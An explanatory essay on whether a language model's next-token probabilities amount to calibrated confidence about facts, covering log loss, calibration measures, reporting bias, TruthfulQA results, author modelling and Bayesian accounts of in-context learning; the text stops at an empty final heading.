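# Whether optimal prediction of text licenses confident claims about the world

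## Text prediction and calibration

A language model assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in a text. Developers train large models on enormous collections of writing, mostly from the web. People now use these models to answer questions, but the models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths. Their probabilities might help with this problem. If a model predicts text very well, its probabilities are in some sense accurate, so a claim to which it assigns a high probability ought to be likely to be true. Whether that inference holds depends on what the probabilities refer to and on calibration, a statistical property that has more than one meaning for language.

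### From next words to whole texts

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model takes the phrase "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A real model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

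Next-token probabilities are enough to fix the probability of any text, however long. The chain rule of probability says that one multiplies them:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same book, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example small enough to check by hand. Their model looks back only one word, and its counts come from about 9,000 queries to a restaurant guide. It gives "i want english food" a probability of 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031, where the last factor is the chance that the sentence ends there. Looking back only one word is an approximation, but any probability distribution over texts can be factored exactly if each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. A model of the next token and a model of whole documents are therefore mathematically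 the same object.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, infer from this that any model that predicts text can also write it. It does so by sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text, computing the next distribution and drawing again. In the example above, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77 once "all" has been appended. Plain sampling produces each text as often as the model's probabilities imply, so a word with probability 0.45 appears in 45% of draws. Deployed systems often adjust the distribution first. One setting, called temperature (T), raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens, and as T approaches zero the system always picks the top one. Temperature therefore changes how often an answer appears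 without changing the trained model.

Training uses a penalty called log loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred. For the example model, the penalty is 0.82 (in natural logarithms) if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". By the chain rule, these penalties add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the entire text, so lowering log loss is the same as making the training text more probable under the model.

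Log loss also has a property that makes calibration plausible. Suppose that only two tokens can follow some context, and the first follows 70% of the time. A model that gives the first token a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. The average loss is 0.76 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 at 0.5, and it is lowest at 0.7. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. More generally, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that expected log loss is at its minimum only when the model reproduces the true conditional distribution. For a text predictor, though, that is the distribution of text, and Aboulalaâ (2026) observes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that no term in the training objective refers to the world.

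A model with only this training is a base model. Turning it into an assistant takes further stages, called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin list three: instruction tuning on examples of requests and good responses, preference alignment on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict tokens, but on a special corpus. The other two have different objectives, and neither requires probabilities to match the frequencies of ordinary text. Any argument from log loss to calibration therefore applies primarily to base models, and measurements of base and post-trained models do differ.

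### What calibration asks of a forecaster

Weather forecasting provides the standard illustration of calibration. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid described a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of about 30%, and the same match holds at every other value. Calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts, not of a single one. Dawid also stressed that the definition does not require a "true" probability of rain on a particular day, which makes it convenient for claims made in language. Paris is the capital of France, so there is no objective 90% chance that it is, and 90% confidence in the claim gets its meaning from the other claims held with the same confidence.

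Calibration is easy to achieve, however. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some city, and a forecaster announces 30% every morning, whatever the conditions. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless". A second forecaster says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and it rains at exactly those rates. A third says only 0% or 100% and is always right. All three are calibrated, but they differ in what DeGroot and Fienberg call refinement, roughly how close a forecaster's probabilities can get to 0% or 100% without losing calibration.

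DeGroot and Fienberg proved that any strictly proper score splits into a part that measures calibration and a part that measures refinement. In the example, calibration is perfect in all three cases, so the average log losses of 0.61, 0.51 and 0 differ only because of refinement. A good log loss requires both, but a system described as "well calibrated" may distinguish cases well or poorly.

To measure calibration on a finite number of answers, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. A reliability diagram plots this share against average confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 answers.

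| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 250 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 300 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.036 |

The last column adds up to 0.074, which is the expected calibration error. In symbols, with *n* answers in all and bins $B_m$,

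$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share correct and conf the average confidence. Here confidence and accuracy differ by about seven percentage points for a typical answer, always in the direction of overconfidence, and the worst bin is off by twelve.

Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error both leave out important information. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers fall in each bin, so a point that looks alarming may be based on only a few cases. Within a bin, overconfidence on one topic can cancel underconfidence on another. A forecaster who says 30% every day has an expected calibration error of zero if it rains on 30% of days, even though the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

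Training on log loss does not guarantee good calibration. The mathematical result concerns expected loss, but training uses a finite sample. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer image classifier with a newer, much more accurate 110-layer one, and the newer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy. Late in training such a network, error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on those images got worse. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the remaining way to lower the training loss is to become more confident, and that confidence can be misplaced on new examples.

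### Tokens, answers and facts

It is clear which event a rain forecast concerns, but a forecast about language could concern at least three different events. One question is enough to distinguish them. When asked "What is the capital of France?", a model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris", or "The capital of France is Paris".

Suppose the model gives the first token probability 0.5 of being "Paris", 0.2 of being "It" and 0.3 of being "The". These probabilities are forecasts about text. The model has token calibration if, among all the tokens to which it gives probability 0.2, a fifth come next. But the 0.2 for "It" concerns phrasing, so it would be odd to call it a degree of confidence about France. Multiplying the token probabilities in each reply does not help much, because the full sentence and the single word make the same claim but get different probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise*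 (2026) adds that neither next-token training nor preference training requires the probability of an answer to match how often that answer is right.

Measuring answer calibration requires grouping replies by meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many replies to each question and have another language model reduce each reply to a short canonical answer. The three wordings above all become "Paris". If nine in ten samples reduce to "Paris" and one to "Rome", the model's confidence in "Paris" is 0.9. One then takes all the questions where the most common answer has a share of about 0.9 and checks whether that answer matches the reference answer in 90% of them. In multiple-choice tests, a single token such as A, B or C is the whole answer, so token probabilities can be read directly as confidence in answers.

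Factual calibration means that a fraction *q* of the claims held with confidence *q* are true, whether or not they match an answer key. On a carefully made test, the key will mostly match the facts, as it does for the capital of France. But someone wrote the key, and it can be out of date or repeat a popular mistake. A model that makes the same mistake will then look better calibrated than it is. The choice of questions also matters. Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular distribution of questions, so a good result on trivia does not automatically carry over to medicine.

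Token calibration does not guarantee the other two, as is easiest to see in a very simple model. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it, by counting. If "thanks for" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus and "all" follows 440 times, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. Its probabilities are frequencies in the corpus, so it is calibrated on that text. It is only roughly calibrated on similar text, because any finite corpus lacks many acceptable word sequences. Kalai and Vempala point out that such models mostly generate gibberish despite their token calibration. Jurafsky and Martin give a sample from a trigram model of the *Wall Street Journal*, which includes the words "two hundred four oh six three percent of the rates of interest stores".

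The trigram model is like the yearly-average forecaster. When the question about France is followed by "A:" to mark the start of an answer, the model's prediction depends only on the last two tokens, the question mark and the "A:". It therefore predicts whatever usually begins an answer in its corpus, whether or not the question is about France.

This result partly reflects the weakness of trigram models. Unlike a trigram model, a modern model uses the word "France", which gives it far lower log loss, and having the facts helps in predicting the next word of an accurate encyclopedia. The example therefore leaves open whether a very good predictor also has answer or factual calibration, but it shows that such calibration would need some further explanation. Aboulalaâ makes the general point that the event being calibrated is "this token comes next", not "this assertion is true". Kalai and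 Vempala defined a separate notion, generative calibration, for the content of statements.

### Fabrication and abstention

Language models can mislead readers once they are good enough to write plausible sentences rather than gibberish. Kalai and Vempala give the example "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a system that composes the whole sentence from the same probabilities, with no knowledge of the person or the lunch, will almost always produce something false.

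A fabrication is a plausible, specific and false statement, which most of the literature calls a "hallucination". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three answered incorrectly: one said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named a closed-end investment fund, and the third said "Perfect Guard Group Buy". They could have abstained instead, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. But a base model tends to abstain only when abstention is a likely continuation of the text. Often it is not, because people who begin a sentence about someone's lunch, for example, rarely stop to say they don't know what it was.

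A well-calibrated model can also fabricate. If a base model's training data doesn't include a stranger's birthday, the model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Across many strangers, each date is right about once in 365 times, so the model is calibrated. But each sample is a single date, given without qualification, and nearly every one is wrong.

To decide when we can infer "this claim is true" from "this text is likely", we need to know when a text predictor's probabilities also measure the chance that a claim is true, and when predicting well forces a model to fabricate.

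## What a text predictor's probabilities are about

A web page about a town depends on the facts about the town and on what the writer believed, what they thought worth mentioning and how they phrased it. A model that predicts such pages well has to predict the combined effect of these factors, so its probabilities combine the chance that something is true with the chance that somebody would write it. Separating the two formally gives exact conditions under which they coincide.

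### The world, the author and the text

Let *c* be the context, meaning the text so far, and *x* a possible continuation. Let *w* be a state of the world, such as one in which a certain town dates from 1847, and *a* an author with particular beliefs, aims and habits of style. The rules of probability then give

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_{w}\sum_{a} p(w,a \mid c)\; p(x \mid w,a,c)$$

The factor $p(w,a \mid c)$ is the probability of each combination of world and author, given the context. The other factor is the probability that this author, in this world, would continue with *x*. The formula is an identity, so it holds whether or not a model computes anything like it internally. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a closely related account, in which agents with beliefs and desires form intentions to communicate and then produce utterances. A language model is trained only on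 the utterances.

Suppose that the context ends with a question and that the single token "A" is a possible answer. The probability that A is true is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. The probability of the token is the same number if every author writes "A" in those worlds and never in any other, because $p(\text{"A"} \mid w,a,c)$ is then always 1 or 0:

$$p(\text{"A"} \mid c) = \sum_{w:\,A\text{ true in }w}\;\sum_{a} p(w,a \mid c) = P(A \text{ is true} \mid c)$$

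This requires that authors always state the truth in that context and that the answer has only one wording. The user's question must also come from the same distribution as the source text, because the weights in the equation describe the occasions on which *c* occurs in that text. A carefully checked multiple-choice exam comes close to meeting all these requirements, but most writing does not.

### When authors are wrong

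Suppose 1,000 documents give the year a town was founded. 400 of them give the correct year, 1847, but the other 600 copy a mistake and give 1874. The best predictor of these documents gives "1874" a probability of 0.6, for an average log loss of 0.67. A model that gave the correct year a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 1.42. Training on this text therefore pushes a model towards the wrong year.

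The town's history is the same for all 1,000 documents, so only the author varies in the formula. A predictor that had established the right year with certainty would still give "1874" a probability of 0.6, and so would one that had only counted how often each year appears. We can't tell from the number alone which kind of predictor we have. Lowering the temperature makes the wrong year more likely, and at zero the system gives it every time.

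Across many towns, whether the model is factually calibrated depends on how often the majority year is correct. Suppose each of 100 towns has one year in 60% of its documents and another in 40%. If the majority year is correct for 60 of the towns, the model's probability of 0.6 is factually calibrated as well as token-calibrated. If it is correct for 90, the model is underconfident about majority years, and if it is correct for only ten, the model is badly overconfident. Token calibration is perfect in all of these cases. So when a base model is factually calibrated on some topic, that may be partly because of how often the people who wrote about the topic were right.

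Context can change the answer. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 documents introduce the year with "according to the town archive", and 135 of those give 1847. After that phrase, the best predictor gives 1847, the right year, a probability of 0.9, because authors who use the phrase are more likely to have checked. In the other 850 documents, the share with the wrong year rises to 69%. A user can put the phrase in a prompt to make the right year more likely, but this works only to the extent that the phrase is associated with accuracy in the corpus. If careless writers also like to cite the archive, it will help little.

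### When an answer has many wordings

Even if every author is truthful, a model divides its probability among the different ways of stating the truth. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model will put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't on the list. "Puddle" can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath", even though the model gives baths more probability overall. Similarly, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A.".

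Their remedy is to divide the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is:". This favors answers that the question makes more likely, which helps rare phrases. With the largest GPT-3 model, the method raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions (OpenBookQA) but lowered it from 74% to 63% on another (ARC-Easy). The resulting ratios can exceed 1, so they can be used to rank answers but aren't probabilities that an answer is correct.

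Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when splitting probability among synonyms can change a model's answer. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, 0.10 is left for everything unlisted. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be the answer. Listing the options in the prompt concentrates probability on them. With that format and two worked examples, splitting among synonyms could have changed at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models. But listing the options substantially lowered accuracy for some base models, so splitting was only part of what was wrong with the probabilities.

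Open questions have no list of possible answers to show the model, so a confidence figure for an answer has to be the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Sampling replies and grouping them by meaning approximates this sum.

### When the question does not come from the text

Even when authors are truthful and all use the same wording, a text predictor's probabilities can mislead, because people choose what to write about. Suppose that 2% of a brand's kettles fail within a year, and that half of the owners of failed kettles post a review, compared with 1% of the other owners. Out of 10,000 kettles, the 200 that fail produce 100 reviews and the 9,800 that work produce 98. A good predictor of reviews therefore gives a report of failure a probability of about one half. That figure is right for reviewed kettles, but someone who has just bought a kettle and asks how likely it is to fail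 within a year should be told 2%.

Researchers call this reporting bias. Holtzman and colleagues, who take the term from Gordon and Van Durme, note that a language model captures only what people are likely to write on easily crawled websites. More text of the same kind would not correct the bias, since a million reviews would only make the model's estimate of the one half more precise.

The kettle case also shows why a prompt's form matters. A question typed into a chat window may resemble a quiz, a student's homework or a post on a conspiracy forum, and each has its own typical authors and answers. A web-text predictor's probabilities for the answer depend on which of these sources the wording makes likely, and the user may have intended none of them.

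### Two senses of "optimal"

Whether an optimal predictor would still state falsehoods depends on what "optimal" means. In one sense, an optimal model produces each text with the same probability as the source does. It gives zero probability to anything the source would never produce, so, as Kalai and colleagues observe, it would never generate a falsehood if the source contained none. If the source contains errors, the model reproduces them at the same rate, as with the 60% of documents that give 1874.

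Readers of the mathematical literature can easily miss the qualification about error-free text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework a "fact" is any statement the source can produce, whether or not it is true. By that definition, both 1847 and 1874 would be facts about the town. Kalai and Vempala assume a source without falsehoods, so their use of the word causes no problem within the theory, but anyone who applies a result to the web has to restate the assumption.

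In the other sense, an optimal model does as well as possible with the finite data it has. (The next section gives this a Bayesian definition.) The two senses give different probabilities for the stranger's birthday that is absent from the training data. Suppose that the source, if sampled for long enough, would state the date correctly. A model that matched the source would then give the right date a probability of 1. A model that has never seen the date, and has no clue to it, does best by giving each day a probability of 1/365, ignoring leap years and seasonal patterns in births. Its expected log loss is 5.90. Putting half of its probability on one arbitrary date would raise the loss to 6.57, so log loss penalises unfounded confidence here.

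An even spread of probability over 365 possible birthdays is calibrated, but a date drawn from it will be wrong 364 times in 365. The mistake is to state a date with a probability of 0.3% as fact, as in "Her birthday is 14 March", because a reader will take the statement as nearly certain. The same distribution also supports statements that are nearly always true, such as "Her birthday is probably not 14 March", or an honest "I don't know".

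The formula explains why a base model rarely hedges in this way. People who start writing down someone's birthday usually know it, so the model imitates an informed author without having the author's information. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the model gives every date the same probability and the choice among them is arbitrary. Later sections cover how often unseen facts force such errors and what rule should decide between answering and abstaining.

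### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of errors that models learn from their sources. Lin, Hilton and Evans distinguish falsehoods that arise because a model has learned its training distribution badly, such as a wrong product of two large numbers, from "imitative falsehoods", which are likely under that distribution. Better prediction should reduce arithmetic errors but make imitative falsehoods more frequent.

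The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false, so "No comment" passed. A separate score measured whether answers were informative.

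The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Its answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the human. Within model families, the largest models were generally the least truthful. For example, when Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was "You smash a mirror", while the largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

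Since the filtering was aimed at one large model, the trend could have been an artefact of selection. But Lin and colleagues found a similar trend in the GPT-Neo/J models, which played no part in the filtering. Paraphrasing the questions also made little difference. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions was not the main obstacle. These results are good evidence that the models of 2021 were repeating popular errors, though they don't rule out subtler weaknesses in how the models understood the questions.

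The trend with size did not last. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest and that scores seem to rise with scale even among base models. It also introduced a version in which a model chooses between one true and one false answer. On that version, *KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025) reports scores of 97.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97.7% for GPT-5 and 97.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

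These scores overstate the change somewhat. Guessing gives 50%, and *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier picks the true answer 68.9% of the time using only six surface features of the answers and no knowledge of the subject. Composing an answer is also harder than choosing one. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), an automated judge rated a small model, DeepSeek R1 8B, truthful on 70% of the original open-ended questions. Still, surface cues that give 68.9% are far from explaining 97%, and the strongest models avoid most of these misconceptions when asked to choose.

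That success does not show that text probabilities now measure truth, because the high scores come from models with post-training. According to the 2025 update, base models score substantially lower than chat models of similar general ability. The improvement among base models is more interesting, because the argument about imitation implied that they would get worse. They may have improved because better predictors distinguish more finely between contexts. For example, a better predictor may answer a question about mirrors differently in a factual quiz than in a book of folklore.

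### Modelling the speaker

That explanation assumes that models infer something about the author. Andreas argues that accurate prediction encourages this inference, and gives a small demonstration using a hypothetical encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions from a single author, who is not identified.

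Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles. The network generated articles of which 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A linear classifier identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

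The network as a whole has no consistent view of this toy world. Andreas concludes more generally that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we should not expect the model itself to have a belief about a given proposition, only the authors it models in a particular context. On this view, we can't say how confident a base model is that the town dates from 1847 without specifying whom it is imitating.

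Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose how modelling speakers could lead to something more like general truthfulness. Reliable writers may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and a model could use these to group them into a truthful "persona". Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Training on false answers cut the automated judge's figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not improve it.

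These results suggest that the training changed a general tendency, since it is very unlikely to have taught the facts in the test. It is less certain how general that tendency is. On 83 misconception questions from a different source, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of about ten points. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the correct answer, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge.

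In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested what kind of training text lets a model generalize an author's truthfulness. They created equations from artificial authors, who used either the true or a false meaning of each arithmetic operator. When some authors were truthful about nearly all operators, the model could extend a new author's truthfulness to an operator it had never seen that author use. When each author was truthful about a different, scattered set of operators, the model predicted the most truthful new author's answers incorrectly. Both datasets contained the correct answer for every operator, but in the scattered one nothing connected the correct answers with one another.

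*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to distinguish true from false text if falsehoods tend to occur together, even if they don't share a style. Each sequence in the paper's synthetic text contains two claims, either both correct or both random. A model that detects whether the first claim is correct can predict the second better. With very many possible answers, this reduces log loss by the entropy of whether a sequence is correct, which is one bit per sequence if half are correct and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. In a run with 99% correct sequences, the model memorised the correct answers within 1,000 training steps, but an internal signal separating correct from incorrect sequences appeared only after about 7,500.

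Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, was also sensitive to whether the preceding text was true. It assigned the correct completion of a factual statement a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A predictor that infers an unreliable author would be expected to do this. But the false sentences were no evidence against the fact, which is a reason for caution in treating such a model's probabilities as confidence in a claim.

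The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used labelled news articles, in which two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But that label marks an event that the article presents as not having happened, so it would apply even to an accurate report that a strike did not take place. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, which is at best indirect evidence that mistakes do.

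"Truth" also has a limited meaning in these experiments. Ravfogel and colleagues equate it with the answer that is frequent in training for a given subject, which would be 1874 for the town in the earlier example. Such a signal could help a model recognise a false claim that most of its sources contradict, but it would make the model less likely to recognise a true claim that most of them deny. Joshi and colleagues similarly concede that, on their hypothesis, a model could not generalise to contexts in which it had never observed truthful statements.

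If these accounts are broadly right, a model that predicts text better should also better estimate what an informed author would write, and a prompt or later training can select that author. The selection can fail for incidental reasons. Nery and colleagues translated the two-choice TruthfulQA questions into Filipino, keeping their meaning. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 85% to 57% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 95% to 68%, while GPT-5's stayed the same. Weaker command of Filipino may account for much of this, but either way the first two models' answers depended heavily on the language of the question, even though the facts were the same.

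### Meaning and credence

Some researchers doubt that a model trained on text learns anything about the world. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between forms and what speakers intend to communicate. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When one islander asks for help making a weapon against a bear, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears.

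Andreas replies that text carries traces of the states that produced it. He cites an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million product reviews without star ratings, and found a single unit whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was favourable. This is evidence that a model can recover an author's attitude from form alone. Whether it can also recover the facts behind the attitude depends on how strongly the two are correlated, and the kettle reviews show that the correlation can be weak.

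Factual calibration does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. It requires only that stated probabilities match frequencies, and probabilities taken from a table of rainfall records can do that without any understanding of rain. If Bender and Koller are right, the main danger is in new situations, because good calibration on familiar questions would be a by-product of patterns in the text, and there would be no reason to expect it to persist where those patterns no longer apply.

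The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" would change the training text by marking each statement either as something that someone said or as something true. The 600 documents with the wrong year would become 600 true reports that a document gives 1874. The model could then predict such reports with a probability of 0.6 and give a different probability to the marked claim that the town really dates from 1874. That would separate the author from the world, as the formula does. But someone has to decide which statements to mark as true, and the model would be trained to treat any mistakes as true. If the label covers only very secure statements, such as theorems and measurements, the model has to infer how it applies to local history.

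Philosophers frame the underlying question in terms of credence, or degree of confidence in a proposition. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, in *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024), argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. They consider it plausible that the models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if the models have credences, the usual experimental methods may not measure them.

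Raw text probabilities give some reason for that caution. A credence attaches to a proposition, so it should be the same whether the answer is written "USA" or "U.S. of A.", and it should change in response to evidence about the world. The probability of a string differs between the two names and also changes when the context merely suggests a different speaker. Grouping answers by meaning corrects for differences in wording. To correct for differences between speakers, one would have to specify whose answer the model is predicting and have independent reason to think that this author is usually right.

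## Theory: text prediction as Bayesian inference

A model that infers what kind of author wrote a text never observes that author. Bayes's rule describes the ideal way to make this inference, and training on log loss pushes a model towards that ideal even though nobody programs the rule into it.

### The posterior predictive

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Someone draws a coin, tosses it several times, writes down the results, puts it back and starts again. A predictor is trained on these records, which include the results of the tosses but not which kind of coin produced them.

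Of 1,000 typical records, 500 begin with heads, 400 from the 80% coins and 100 from the 20% coins. The second toss is also heads in 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100, so heads follows heads in 340 of the 500 records, or 68% of the time. Since log loss is strictly proper, 0.68 is the probability that minimises the expected loss.

A Bayesian gets the same number by another route. The first head raises the probability that this is an 80% coin from 0.5 to 0.8, so the chance of a second head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation averaged over the hypotheses, each weighted by the evidence so far. It rises to 0.76 after two heads and returns to 0.5 after a head and a tail. In general, if θ stands for the hidden source of a sequence,

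$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\theta} p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta, x_{1:n})\; p(\theta \mid x_{1:n})$$

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) sets out the link between this formula and training, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss et al., 2025) gives a short proof. When sequences come from many sources, the expected log loss of any predictor exceeds that of the posterior predictive by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if the two are identical. A predictor that minimises expected log loss must therefore make the same predictions as a Bayesian whose prior for each source equals that source's frequency in the training distribution.

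*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for a trained network to predict as an ideal Bayesian would: some setting of its parameters must represent the Bayesian solution, and training must find that setting. Networks seem to reach this solution on small prediction and decision tasks. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) found that trained networks behaved like the ideal Bayesian and even had a similar computational structure. Nobody can check this directly for a model trained on web text, because nobody can write down the ideal Bayesian predictions for that text.

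Training fixes the prior, and a prompt can only add evidence to it. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins whose chance of heads was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. In theory, a long enough string of tosses in the prompt can make such a network a near-perfect predictor of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. But no prompt can make it an ideal predictor of a coin drawn from a bag of 20% and 80% coins. That requires a posterior with peaks at both values, and more tosses concentrate the network's posterior around a single value. The researchers succeeded by changing the network's weights instead.

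### What the hidden variable is

The best-known application of this idea to language models is an explanation of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the typical structure of a short biography, which governs how one word leads to another. A model has to infer the concept to continue a document coherently. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the model can infer the task in the same way.

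Inferring the right concept from a prompt is difficult because prompts don't look like training documents. A biography goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but a prompt listing people's nationalities may jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which biographies rarely do. Xie and colleagues proved that a predictor that fits the training distribution perfectly can still find the right concept. The main condition is that each example must add more evidence for the right concept over every alternative than the unusual transitions between examples remove. Under this condition, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which emit each token from an unobserved state and then move to the next state.

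Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompts were built from concepts absent from training. A 12-layer Transformer had a log loss of 1.33 on held-out text and 81% accuracy on prompts, while an LSTM, an older type of network, had a loss of 1.35 and 96% accuracy. A low loss is therefore limited evidence of accuracy on such prompts, which are so improbable as training text that mistakes on them add almost nothing to the loss.

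Later accounts use the same mathematics with different hidden variables. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a version in which the hidden variable is a topic or task that the model extracts from the examples. Genewein and colleagues also use a task, while Andreas uses the author's beliefs, goals and intentions.

None of these variables is itself the state of the world, so inferring one correctly informs a model about the world only to the extent that documents of that kind are accurate. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the right answer to a prompt is by definition the most likely continuation under the concept, whether or not it is true.

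The argument from log loss applies differently to the world than to authors and tasks, because all of the documents in a training corpus come from the same world. The corpus contains millions of authors, so a model can learn how common each type is. Defining the best possible prediction from finite data, as in the case of the stranger's birthday, requires averaging over possible states of the world, weighted by how well each explains the whole corpus. That average also needs a prior, which training can't supply by sampling other worlds. Part of the prior comes from the network's design and training procedure, and part comes from similar facts. For example, a model that has seen many birthdays can learn that they are spread fairly evenly over the year and apply this to a stranger.

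### Calibrated on average

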